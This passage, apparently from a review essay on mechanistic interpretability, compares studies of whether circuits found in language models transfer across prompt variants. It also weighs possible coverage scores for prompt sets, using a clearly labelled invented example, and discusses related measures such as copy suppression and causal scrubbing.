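Transfer between templates depended on direction here too. Activations that the researchers copied from other templates into the simplest one worked, but activations from the simplest template didn't work well in the others. These tests concern function. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different agreement templates can also trigger structurally different circuits in GPT-2 small.

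In GPT-2 small and Llama, the IOI circuits found on active ABBA and BABA prompts did about as well on passive prompts as the dedicated circuit, or better. In a passive prompt such as "John was given a drink by", the right answer is still Mary, although she is now the giver, so this result fits an algorithm that ignores the verb and looks for the name that hasn't been repeated. In Qwen, the two circuits scored lower, at 0.93 and 0.91, against 1.06 for the dedicated one.

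All three models' circuits lost faithfulness when the people were called "Person X" and "Person Y", and when circuits for two people were tested on prompts in which two people give something to a third. The same algorithm should work in both cases. Llama's circuit had the largest drop with three people, to 0.57 compared with 0.98 for the dedicated circuit. GPT-2 small's three-person result is harder to interpret because the model itself gets only about 61 percent of those prompts right.

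A published algorithm therefore doesn't reliably predict which prompts a circuit will hold on. It doesn't predict the trouble with letters or three people, and it wrongly predicts that the circuit will fail on DoubleIO, where the model reuses all the same heads.

The same change can also affect models differently. Swapping the order of the two names lowered the score of GPT-2 small's ABBA circuit by 0.33, but lowered that of Qwen's by only 0.04. A list of variants that covers the important differences for one model might miss those for another, so researchers would have to check the list again for each model.

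## Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

One could measure a prompt set's coverage by tracing a circuit for each prompt and counting the different circuits. Similarly, a fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program take a new jump. But the fuzzer records jumps the program took, while a circuit is the result of a search, which may return two different sets of edges for the same computation. The count of circuits would then overstate the number of mechanisms the prompts reach. It could also understate that number if the same components do different things on different prompts.

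### Prompt families in the IOI task

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. Its method, ACC++, identifies why each attention head attends where it does, so it needs neither patching nor a corrupted prompt.

A head's attention weights depend on how the residual stream at one position matches the residual stream at others along directions that the head's weights determine. ACC++ splits what each earlier component wrote into parts, called signals, along these directions and estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight. It then removes the strongest signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the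 correct name and repeats this process back towards the earliest layers.

Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in 15 wordings and both name orders (ABBA and BABA), with 100 prompts for each combination, or 3,000 in all. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped. In all three models the circuits formed groups, or prompt families, but the families followed different features of the prompts:

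| Model | What the families follow |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order, with a clear split between ABBA and BABA |
| Pythia-160M | Wording, with little sign of a split by name order |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither cleanly, though ABBA and BABA prompts tend to separate |

In Gemma, two circuits from the same template differ about as much as two circuits from anywhere in the prompt set. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are similar in size and design, so the contrast between them is more surprising.

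The families were most distinct when two edges counted as the same only if they carried the same signal. Comparing components alone, or edges without their signals, gave less distinct families. For each family, Franco and colleagues chose as a representative the traced circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, then compared the signals that attention heads receive in different representatives. Some signals recur across families, while in other cases different heads play similar roles.

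A later version of the paper, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reports that heads receive systematically different signals in different families, and interprets these as distinct mechanisms for identifying the recipient. It also reports that a model handling IOI in four languages reuses components across them, although the signals are often specific to one language.

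Differences in signals are better evidence of distinct mechanisms than differences in edges, because they concern the information the heads use. But as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues didn't test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts. Rai and colleagues partly fill this gap for GPT-2 small, where their BABA circuit worked on ABBA prompts but their ABBA circuit didn't work on BABA prompts. Name order therefore affects which edges GPT-2 small needs, but a failure in only one direction doesn't establish that the model has two separate mechanisms.

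### Templates that share almost no edges

Circuits can differ when only the sample of prompts changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls this resampling variance and attributes part of it to how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope of the loss, even though the activation may change a lot between some blends of the clean and corrupted prompts and hardly at all between others.

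Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 between the corrupted prompt and a halfway blend, then from 1 to 10 between that blend and the clean prompt. The slope of the loss with respect to the activation is 5 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the loss changes by 1 × 5 + 9 × 0 = 5. EAP-IG weights both slopes equally, so it multiplies the total change in the activation by the average slope and gets 10 × 2.5 = 25. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in the activation over that step and adds the results, which gives 5.

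To compare the methods, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and used each method to find a circuit for each sample. They did this for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in four models. The four CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and were about as faithful. Some apparent differences between circuits therefore come from the scoring method.

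However, CEAP didn't remove the differences between templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits found separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also varied by template on IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

These templates may call for different computations. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb agrees with the noun just before it. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model has to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence, with another noun in between. The researchers swapped the circuits for these two prompts, which had an edge overlap of 0.13. They measured the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones:

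| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the senators prompt makes the model favour the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt. The paper presents this as a warning about trying to control a model by intervening on its circuits. But the circuit from the teachers prompt still favours the right form on the senators prompt, so this is another one-way transfer. The comparison also involves only two prompts.

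The paper argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in unlimited templates and different templates activate different circuits. But unlimited templates could still share a small number of circuits, just as a program can accept infinitely many inputs and have only a few branches. The paper lists 30 agreement templates, yet the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two groups. The conclusion would be more convincing if new templates kept producing new groups, and if circuits from those groups failed on each other's prompts.

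The researchers also tested whether sparse models, in which training forces most weights to zero, use one circuit for every template. One task was to close a quotation mark and bracket in Python code. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average overlap between circuits from different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34. But overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, and overlap between templates was slightly higher, about 0.37, in two ordinary models. These figures are far above the 0.03 expected by chance for circuits of this size, so near-zero overlap between templates isn't universal.

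### Circuits from common and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts without changing the task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. The rule is the same for common and rare words, so any difference between the circuits is unlikely to come from what the task requires.

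They divided words into four bands according to how often they occur in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition mixed words from all four. For each of the five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each. Repeating this in five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. Their average edge overlaps were:

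| Model | Two circuits from the same band | Two circuits from different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4b, a common-word circuit and a rare-word circuit overlap by about 0.37, but two circuits from the same frequency band overlap by only about 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model has two mechanisms. Word frequency has a statistically reliable effect in every model, but the effect amounts to between 8 and 55 edges in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges.

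To test transfer, the researchers ran each circuit on test prompts from all five conditions, ablating every edge outside the circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits gave the right word on 88 percent of prompts from their own condition and 86 percent of prompts from the others. The difference was similarly small in the other four models.

These averages hide an asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72 percent on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the study with subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which fits this explanation. Even so, calling the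 circuits interchangeable overstates how well the common-word circuits in Pythia-1.4b work on rare words.

The researchers also looked for a core that the circuits share. The edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71 percent of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14 percent in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was too unstable to use. Edges that appeared in only one condition recovered no accuracy on their own, and only 1 to 2 percent of them appeared in all three extractions. If rare words had their own mechanism, its edges should recur more often.

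In a further test, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges common to all five conditions and added edges specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit carried over. In Pythia-70m, 81 percent carried over. They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such edges add almost nothing. But in every model, the gain on the band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. They may therefore have added all the other edges in the band's circuit. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer, but it is little evidence about single-condition edges.

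Finally, they copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In every model except the smallest, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This worked best in late layers (layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160m, for example), when the model may already have found the word to copy. The models therefore seem to represent the answer the same way for common and rare words, but the test is less informative about how they find it.

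### Could the transfer test have missed a difference?

A transfer test is only convincing if it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case where they knew there were two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt is a cue. Under one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy whatever followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table it memorised during training.

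Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the later attention heads impaired copying but not recall, while disabling the later MLP blocks impaired recall but not copying. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer test on these six models:

| Measure | Circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Result of the transfer test | Accuracy almost unchanged | Accuracy of 58 percent |

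The test compares the right answer only with the answer that the other rule would give, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Adding the edges specific to one rule also did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate parts of a network. Two mechanisms that share most of their components, or that compete within a large pretrained model, would be harder to detect.

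The study also has limited statistical power to detect small differences. Depending on the model, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 for circuits tested on their own band, or about three to six of the 225 test prompts per condition. It could easily miss a special mechanism that only one rare-word prompt in a hundred requires.

Bayat Makou and colleagues detected a small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in all five models. They attribute it to replacing ablated values with those from a corrupted prompt, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But the three largest models performed close to chance with zeros, which left little room for an advantage to appear. With averages as replacement values, the advantage in Pythia-1.4b was larger (0.048) but not statistically significant. A small real effect therefore remains possible.

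A transfer test can also be too lenient. A source-level test would have raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.22 to 0.85. Such a test restores edges that the search had rejected, so nearly any circuit might appear to transfer. Even an edge-level test keeps or removes an edge at every prompt position at once, so it wouldn't detect whether common and rare words used the same edge at different positions.

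### Several circuits for the same prompts

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* keeps the prompts fixed and changes the search. The researchers trained a mask that switches each edge of GPT-2 on or off, rewarding it for performing IOI with few edges. They then trained another mask with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first. The resulting subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both prefer the right name on 100 percent of prompts. They share 96 edges, an overlap of

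96 / 2,351 ≈ 0.041

Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice the chance level but still very small. The researchers later found 20 such subgraphs for the task, and the set of edges they all shared kept shrinking as the number grew. They also found a subgraph with just three edges, and none of the three was indispensable, because the search could still find good subgraphs without it.

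The paper concludes that several mechanisms for one task coexist in the model. It distinguishes them from backup heads, which stay mostly inactive until a researcher disables the main ones. But the evidence doesn't show that the intact model uses all of these subgraphs. The search can choose among an enormous number of combinations of edges, and it sets everything outside the chosen subgraph to zero, so it might assemble a small network that solves the task using parts in a way the full model normally doesn't. The test is also fairly easy to pass, since the subgraph only has to rank one name above another, without reproducing the size of the model's preference.

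With either subgraph removed, the rest of the model ranks the right name higher on only about 46 percent of prompts, no better than guessing. Yet removing one subgraph leaves more than 90 percent of the other's edges in place. Either the few missing edges matter a great deal, or the second subgraph only works when the search has disabled most of the model. Either way, the model does not have two independent routes that can each do the task without the other.

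The 20 subgraphs are a problem for a coverage measure whichever interpretation is right, because the number of circuits could rise from 1 to 20 without anyone adding a prompt. A branch count doesn't have this problem, since a program normally takes the same branches when it runs on the same input.

### Counting components or neurons

The answer also depends on what a circuit is made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with circuits of individual MLP neurons. It covered six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

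For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the prompt's circuit was the highest-scoring 10 percent of units. The task's circuit was the units that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. Consistency was measured by reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 100 units and 80 are in the task circuit, that prompt's share is 80 percent.

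The experiment measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy each task lost when its own circuit was disabled with how much it lost, on average, when one of the other five tasks' circuits was disabled. If disabling the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 40 percentage points, and disabling another task's circuit lowers it by 30 on average, the specificity gap is 10 points.

| Measure | EAP-IG | RelP |
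|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, components | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Median reuse, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

(RelP is another attribution method, which replaces the slope with a score passed back from layer to layer.)

Component circuits look almost the same across prompts. But with EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit does hardly more damage than disabling another task's. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but the circuits for two prompts from the same task share few neurons.

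The composition of the component circuits helps explain their lack of specificity. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, so it has 234 components, and a circuit made of the top 10 percent has about 23. In the EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma models, more than 93 percent of the components were MLP blocks. A typical circuit in Gemma-2 2B therefore contains most of the model's MLP blocks and hardly anything else, and disabling them would damage performance on almost any task.

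Overlap between component circuits can be a poor guide to whether two tasks use the same mechanism. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Counting circuits as sets of components would make one prompt seem to cover almost as much as a thousand, while counting them as sets of neurons would make nearly every prompt seem to reach something new. Software testers have the same difficulty with statements and paths, but every statement and path corresponds to something the program does. Li and Subramani's results don't establish which unit, if either, corresponds to a mechanism. Heads and MLP blocks can take part in many computations, and different neurons may contribute to the same computation.

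### When should a new circuit count as a new mechanism?

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things:

| Study | What changed | Evidence on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | None |
| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Sentence template | One pair of prompts, which transferred one way |
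| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Broad transfer, weaker from common words to rare ones |
| *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | The edges the search could cheaply reuse | Not applicable, because the task stayed the same |
| Li and Subramani | The task, and the unit counted | Disabling another task's components did similar damage |

Changing the sentence can change the steps needed to find the answer, but replacing common words with rare ones does not change them, at least in a copying task. A model could therefore use one copying mechanism for all words and several mechanisms for agreement.

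Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence alone for a different mechanism, since repeated searches on the same kind of prompt can also give low overlap. A researcher should therefore measure how much circuits differ between repeated searches before comparing them across groups of prompts. If circuits differ more between groups than between repeated searches, the next step is to run each circuit on the other group's prompts, keeping only that circuit's edges.

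How to judge the result of that test isn't obvious. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried the copying task in Pythia-160m without the ten extra words between the target and the repeated sequence. The circuits' accuracies were:

| Circuit found on | Tested without the extra words | Tested with the extra words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without the extra words | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with the extra words | 88.9% | 92.4% |

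The circuit found without the extra words loses only 2.3 points when they are present, which suggests that it transfers well. But on prompts with the extra words, it scores 12 points less than the circuit found on them, which would look like a failure by the shortfall measure that Rai and colleagues used. The circuit found with the extra words scores higher on both kinds of prompt, so the other circuit is probably just worse. Comparing both circuits on both kinds of prompt avoids mistaking a poor circuit for a new mechanism.

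A circuit can transfer from one group of prompts to another even if the model uses a different mechanism for each. A large circuit can contain the edges for both mechanisms and work on both groups, as Rai and colleagues' mixed arithmetic and entity-binding circuit did. Shared edges can also carry different signals, as Franco and colleagues reported for IOI. Comparing the signals after a successful transfer would help detect such cases.

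Two groups of prompts are the best candidates for separate mechanisms when each group's circuit is faithful on its own prompts and clearly fails on the other's. Only seven of the 136 pairs in Rai and colleagues' study failed in both directions, and some of those failures were marginal. No one has yet run each wording family's circuit in Pythia-160M on the other families' prompts, so the 15 wordings could represent anything from one mechanism to 15.

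## Could a prompt set be given a coverage score?

To calculate a coverage score, someone has to decide what to count and where the full list comes from. For a prompt set, the list could contain sentence patterns, edges of the model, prompt families, or texts on which the circuit ought to work. These choices lead to four different scores:

| Score | Numerator | Denominator | What 100% would mean |
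|---|---|---|---|
| Slot score | Combinations of template choices that occur in the prompt set | All combinations of those choices | Every listed combination occurs at least once |
| Edge score | Edges from the denominator that matter on at least one prompt in the set | Edges that matter on at least one prompt in a wider collection | The set reaches every important edge that the collection reaches |
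| Family score | Families with at least one prompt in the set | Families found in a wider collection | The set includes every known family |
| Distribution score | Inputs on which the circuit stays faithful | All inputs in a reference distribution | The circuit works on the whole distribution |

Circuit researchers have published most of what is needed to compute the slot, edge and family scores, but they don't seem to report any of the three as a percentage, so these scores are hypothetical. Some published measures are closer to the distribution score, although none is exactly the share of inputs on which a circuit stays faithful.

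### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a small model picks the recipient in sentences about giving. (The model and all the numbers are invented.) The sentences vary in three ways. Either person's name can come first, the giver can appear as "John" or "he", and the prompt can end with "gave a drink to" or just "gave". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The order of the names makes no difference to this model, so each row of the table covers both orders:

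| Ending of the prompt | Share of giving sentences in news articles | Edges that matter |
|---|---|---|
| John gave a drink to | 50% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| John gave | 30% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| he gave a drink to | 15% | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| he gave | 5% | 1, 2, 9, 10 |

Two kinds of prompt belong to the same family if their edges overlap by at least 0.5. The two "John" rows overlap by 5/6, and every other pair overlaps by less than 0.5, so there are three families. A circuit counts as faithful on a prompt if it contains every edge that matters for that prompt.

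The researcher uses only prompts that end with "John gave a drink to", in both name orders, and finds a circuit made of edges 1 to 6. The four scores are:

- Slot score: 2 of 8 combinations, or 25 percent.
- Edge score: 6 of 10 edges, or 60 percent.
- Family score: 1 of 3 families, or 33 percent.
- Distribution score: 50 + 30 = 80 percent of the giving sentences in news articles.

The edge score is higher than the family score because the families share edges 1 and 2. The distribution score is higher still because the sentences the researcher left out are fairly rare and the circuit also happens to work on "John gave".

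A second researcher uses equal numbers of all eight combinations, which gives slot, edge and family scores of 100 percent. But suppose each edge scores 1 on the prompts where it matters and 0 elsewhere, and the circuit keeps only edges that average at least 0.3. Edges 6 to 10 each matter on a quarter of the prompts, so they average 0.25 and drop out. The remaining circuit, edges 1 to 5, is faithful only on "John gave", so the better prompt set has produced a worse circuit, with a distribution score of 30 percent.

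With a cut-off of 0.2 instead, the circuit would keep all ten edges and work on every sentence. The slot, edge and family scores describe the prompts, while the distribution score also depends on how the researcher turns those prompts into a circuit.

### Slot combinations

The slot score is the easiest to calculate, because it doesn't require running the model. It also shows exactly which sentences to write next. The prompt set that Franco and colleagues used for IOI was built to include every combination of wording and name order, so its slot score is 100 percent.

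However, the score depends on which choices someone puts on the list. The wordings in that set vary the introductory clauses and connecting words but not the roles of the two people. If the list also included whether the giver appears as a pronoun, and none of the prompts used a pronoun for the giver, the score would fall to 50 percent. Each further two-way choice that the prompts don't vary would halve the score again, even with the same prompts and model.

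Some combinations may also be unusable. If the two people are Mary and Anna, "she gave a drink to" has no single right answer. A list that crosses every pair of names with every pronoun would include items that no valid prompt can cover, like unreachable code in a program. But a person can usually recognise these combinations by reading them.

More seriously, the score gives every combination equal weight, whether or not the model treats them differently. In the invented example, half of the distinctions in the list come from name order, which doesn't affect the model. A list could also omit the one distinction that matters. An IOI list that omits the object would have this flaw if GPT-2 small responds differently to kisses and necklaces.

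### Edges in a wider collection

The edge score avoids this problem by counting the connections the model relies on. Like the causal measures of neural-network coverage, it requires choosing a corrupted prompt and a threshold for what counts as an important effect. Its denominator is more realistic than the total number of edges in the model because it leaves out edges that don't matter on any prompt in the collection.

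But the collection can be too narrow, and the score can't detect omissions that the prompt set shares with it. If the first researcher's collection contained no pronouns, edges 7 to 10 would disappear from the denominator and the edge score would be 6/6, or 100 percent.

A larger collection brings a different difficulty, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose 500 edges really matter, and a scoring method wrongly flags each of 30,000 other edges on one prompt in a thousand. Over a collection of 1,000 prompts, the chance that it flags a particular irrelevant edge at least once is

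1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so about 19,000 irrelevant edges enter the denominator. A set of 100 prompts from the collection would pick up about 2,900 of them. Even if those 100 prompts reached all 500 edges that matter, their edge score would be only about 3,400/19,500, or 17 percent.

Requiring an edge to pass the threshold on at least five of the 1,000 prompts would cut the number of irrelevant edges to about 110 (if the mistakes are independent). But it would also remove any real edge that matters on fewer than five prompts, and finding rarely used edges is one of the main reasons to measure coverage.

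The closest published measure is Li and Subramani's reuse, which is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. The edge score instead measures how much of the wider collection the prompt set reaches. A set of near-identical prompts would have high reuse but could have a very low edge score.

Measured reuse can also depend strongly on the threshold for counting a component as common. With EAP-IG, the mean reuse of components was 60.8 percent when a component had to appear in 85 percent of the prompt circuits, but only 38.5 percent when it had to appear in all of them. An edge score would therefore need to be reported with its threshold.

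Even a perfect list of edges would leave out combinations of edges. A prompt set could use edge 3 on one prompt and edge 9 on another without including any prompt that uses both, just as a fuzzer can cover every branch in a program and still miss most paths through it.

### Sorting prompts into families

A family score treats the whole pattern of edges as one item, but it needs a method for deciding which prompts belong together. Franco and colleagues repeatedly merge the most similar circuits to build a tree, so the number of families depends on where someone cuts it.

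Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), which sorts the prompts into groups before an ordinary circuit search. The version that they tested, DCD-Cluster, works like this:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, without averaging over prompts.
2. Ignoring signs, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99 percent of the prompt's total score. Mark these edges 1 and the rest 0. If five edges score 60, −30, 9, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the first three hold 99 of the total 100, so only they get a 1.
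3. Compress each prompt's row of ones and zeros into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each prompt to the group whose average is nearest, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group, which gives K circuits instead of one.

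DCD-Cluster groups prompts without using their task or variant labels, so the researchers could check the groups against those labels. They tested it on mixtures of about 1,000 prompts and compared the results with random groups of the same sizes. In all three models, when a mixture contained different tasks, every group held prompts from only one task.

Variants of a single task are a harder test. The clearest cases are the seven pairs in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts, and DCD-Cluster separated the variants in all seven. For the IOI pairs, no group mixed prompts from the two variants. For the entity-binding pairs, 87 to 99 percent of prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50 percent expected from random assignment.

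The circuits from these groups were less clear-cut. In four of the seven cases, different circuits were faithful on different variants, and a fifth showed this pattern more weakly. Random groups also produced a boundary between the variants in two of the seven cases. For the other 129 pairs, in which at least one circuit had transferred, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping.

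Some of those apparent failures may be correct results. For example, DCD-Cluster did not separate entity-binding prompts that use commas from those that use full stops. In Qwen, the circuit found on the full-stop prompts scored 0.45 on those same prompts, while the comma circuit scored 1.07 on them. The full-stop circuit therefore seems poor, and the model may well handle both kinds of punctuation the same way.

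In GPT-2 small, most ABBA prompts fell into one group and most BABA prompts into another. This split matches the families that Franco and colleagues found with a different method, tracing signals. In Qwen and Llama, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group.

The biggest obstacle to a family score is choosing K, the number of groups, because K is the denominator. For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose it with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random data would. Within a single task, this rule gave a median of 10 groups where there were only two or three variants, so they set K to the known number of variants. The successful separations therefore show what the method can do when it is given the number of groups.

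The score also depends on the clustering algorithm. For the same mixture of IOI prompts in Qwen, four versions of the method produced 3, 5, 6 and 7 families. A prompt set that reached three families would score 100 percent with one version and 43 percent with another. Clustering alone can't settle whether any of these families is a separate mechanism.

A prompt set can also get a high family score while covering a family thinly, since one prompt is enough to count. In an ordinary search, averaging could then remove that family's edges from the circuit. DCD reduces this risk by giving each family its own circuit. In the invented example, separate circuits for the three families would together work on all four kinds of sentence, even with the stricter cut-off.

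### The share of prompts on which a circuit works

Rai and colleagues use a measure called best-of-K faithfulness to check whether a group of circuits covers their test prompts. For each prompt, they take the highest faithfulness that any of the K circuits achieves, then average these values over the test set. They describe this as a coverage sanity check and don't treat a high value as evidence that the groups are right.

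Adding another circuit can never lower the best score on a prompt, so the measure tends to rise with K even if the groups are random, which is why the researchers compare it with random groups. The measure also favors overshooting, since it ranks a circuit that scores 1.90 on a prompt above one that scores 0.95. It selects the circuit after the results are known, while someone explaining a new prompt would need a way to choose in advance. Rai and colleagues leave that problem open.

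Best-of-K faithfulness is an average, like ordinary faithfulness, so it doesn't measure how many prompts the circuits work on. A distribution score would need a rule for deciding whether a circuit is faithful on a given prompt, such as requiring a score between 0.8 and 1.2.

Faithfulness can be unstable on single prompts, however. If the full model has a logit difference of 0.6, the ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 0.9, then

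f = (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 4

although the circuit and the model differ by only 0.3. A limit on the difference between their predictions would avoid dividing by such a small number.

Whatever the rule, the distribution score favors larger circuits, and the full model would score 100 percent, so the score is only informative alongside the circuit's size. The score can also be high when nobody understands what the circuit does, because it tests whether a set of edges reproduces the output, not whether a description of those edges is correct.

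### Explanations tested on ordinary text

Some researchers have tested explanations on existing text instead of prompts written for the test. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tried to explain what a single attention head in GPT-2 small does across OpenWebText, an open replication of the web text used to train GPT-2. The head, L10H7, lowers the model's confidence in words that have already appeared. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends to the first "love" and reduces that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

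Earlier researchers had found similar heads using narrow sets of prompts, on which the heads seemed to push the model towards the wrong answer. The right answer to an IOI prompt is a name that has already appeared, so a head that suppresses repeated words makes that answer less likely. On ordinary text, the same behaviour improves the model's predictions overall. Studying the head on a wider distribution therefore changed the explanation of what it does, as well as testing that explanation.

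To measure how much of the head's behaviour they had explained, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression. At each point in the text, they kept the head's response only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly as the next word. They also kept only the part of that response that lowers the same token's logit. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones:

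effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(head removed)

Each D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions, averaged over OpenWebText. The second D is measured with the head's whole direct effect on the output replaced by an average. The result was 76.9 percent.

This isn't the share of texts on which the explanation works. Imagine ten predictions. Removing the head changes nine of them by 0.01 each and the tenth by 1.00. Suppose copy suppression explains none of the effect on the first nine, but reduces the change in the tenth to 0.15. The effect explained is

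1 − (9 × 0.01 + 0.15) / (9 × 0.01 + 1.00) ≈ 0.78

so an explanation that works on one prediction in ten can still account for 78 percent of the effect. Weighting by effect makes sense for a head that does very little most of the time, but it answers a different question from a distribution score. In the actual data, the explanation did best where the head mattered most. Among the 1 percent of predictions that the head affected most, it accounted for 88.1 percent of the effect.

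McDougall and colleagues also report a figure that counts individual cases. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if an earlier word was among the model's ten most likely predictions, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. In the sample, 80 percent of cases met all three conditions. This figure is close to a distribution score, but its reference distribution contains only the cases where the head helps most. It also covers only one head, and the researchers don't explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is.

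Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a more general test. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and what information they use, then replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist.

An application of this method, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, studied a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text has mentioned "Angela Merkel" and "Angela" appears again, they make "Merkel" more likely. On the test text, the model had a loss of 0.160. Feeding the induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap of 0.053 that it recovers:

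loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

The standard account of induction heads recovered 35 percent, corresponding to a loss of about 0.194. It makes separate claims about what information the heads search for, where they look and what they copy. Tested one at a time, these claims recovered 51, 79 and 90 percent, so the first was the least accurate. Allowing the heads to use more information, such as the last three tokens instead of one, eventually raised the combined figure to 91 percent. Two more specific hypotheses recovered 86 and 89 percent.

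A vaguer hypothesis has an advantage, as a large circuit does, because the test replaces less of the model. A hypothesis that everything matters would recover 100 percent. The result can also fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent, so, as the researchers point out, it isn't really a fraction.

The researchers used ordinary text but tested only the predictions where the latest token was on a list of tokens after which repetition is especially informative. To make the list, they compared a rule based on ordinary word pairs with a rule that also takes account of repetition earlier in the text. A token qualified if the second rule predicted the next token better on average. They acknowledge that testing on this subset amounts to a weaker claim about all the text, and that including every token lowers the percentage.

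*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) comes closest to reporting a share of prompts. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, by building attribution graphs, each of which traces the steps from one prompt to one output. The graphs use a replacement model whose units are easier to interpret than the original neurons. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

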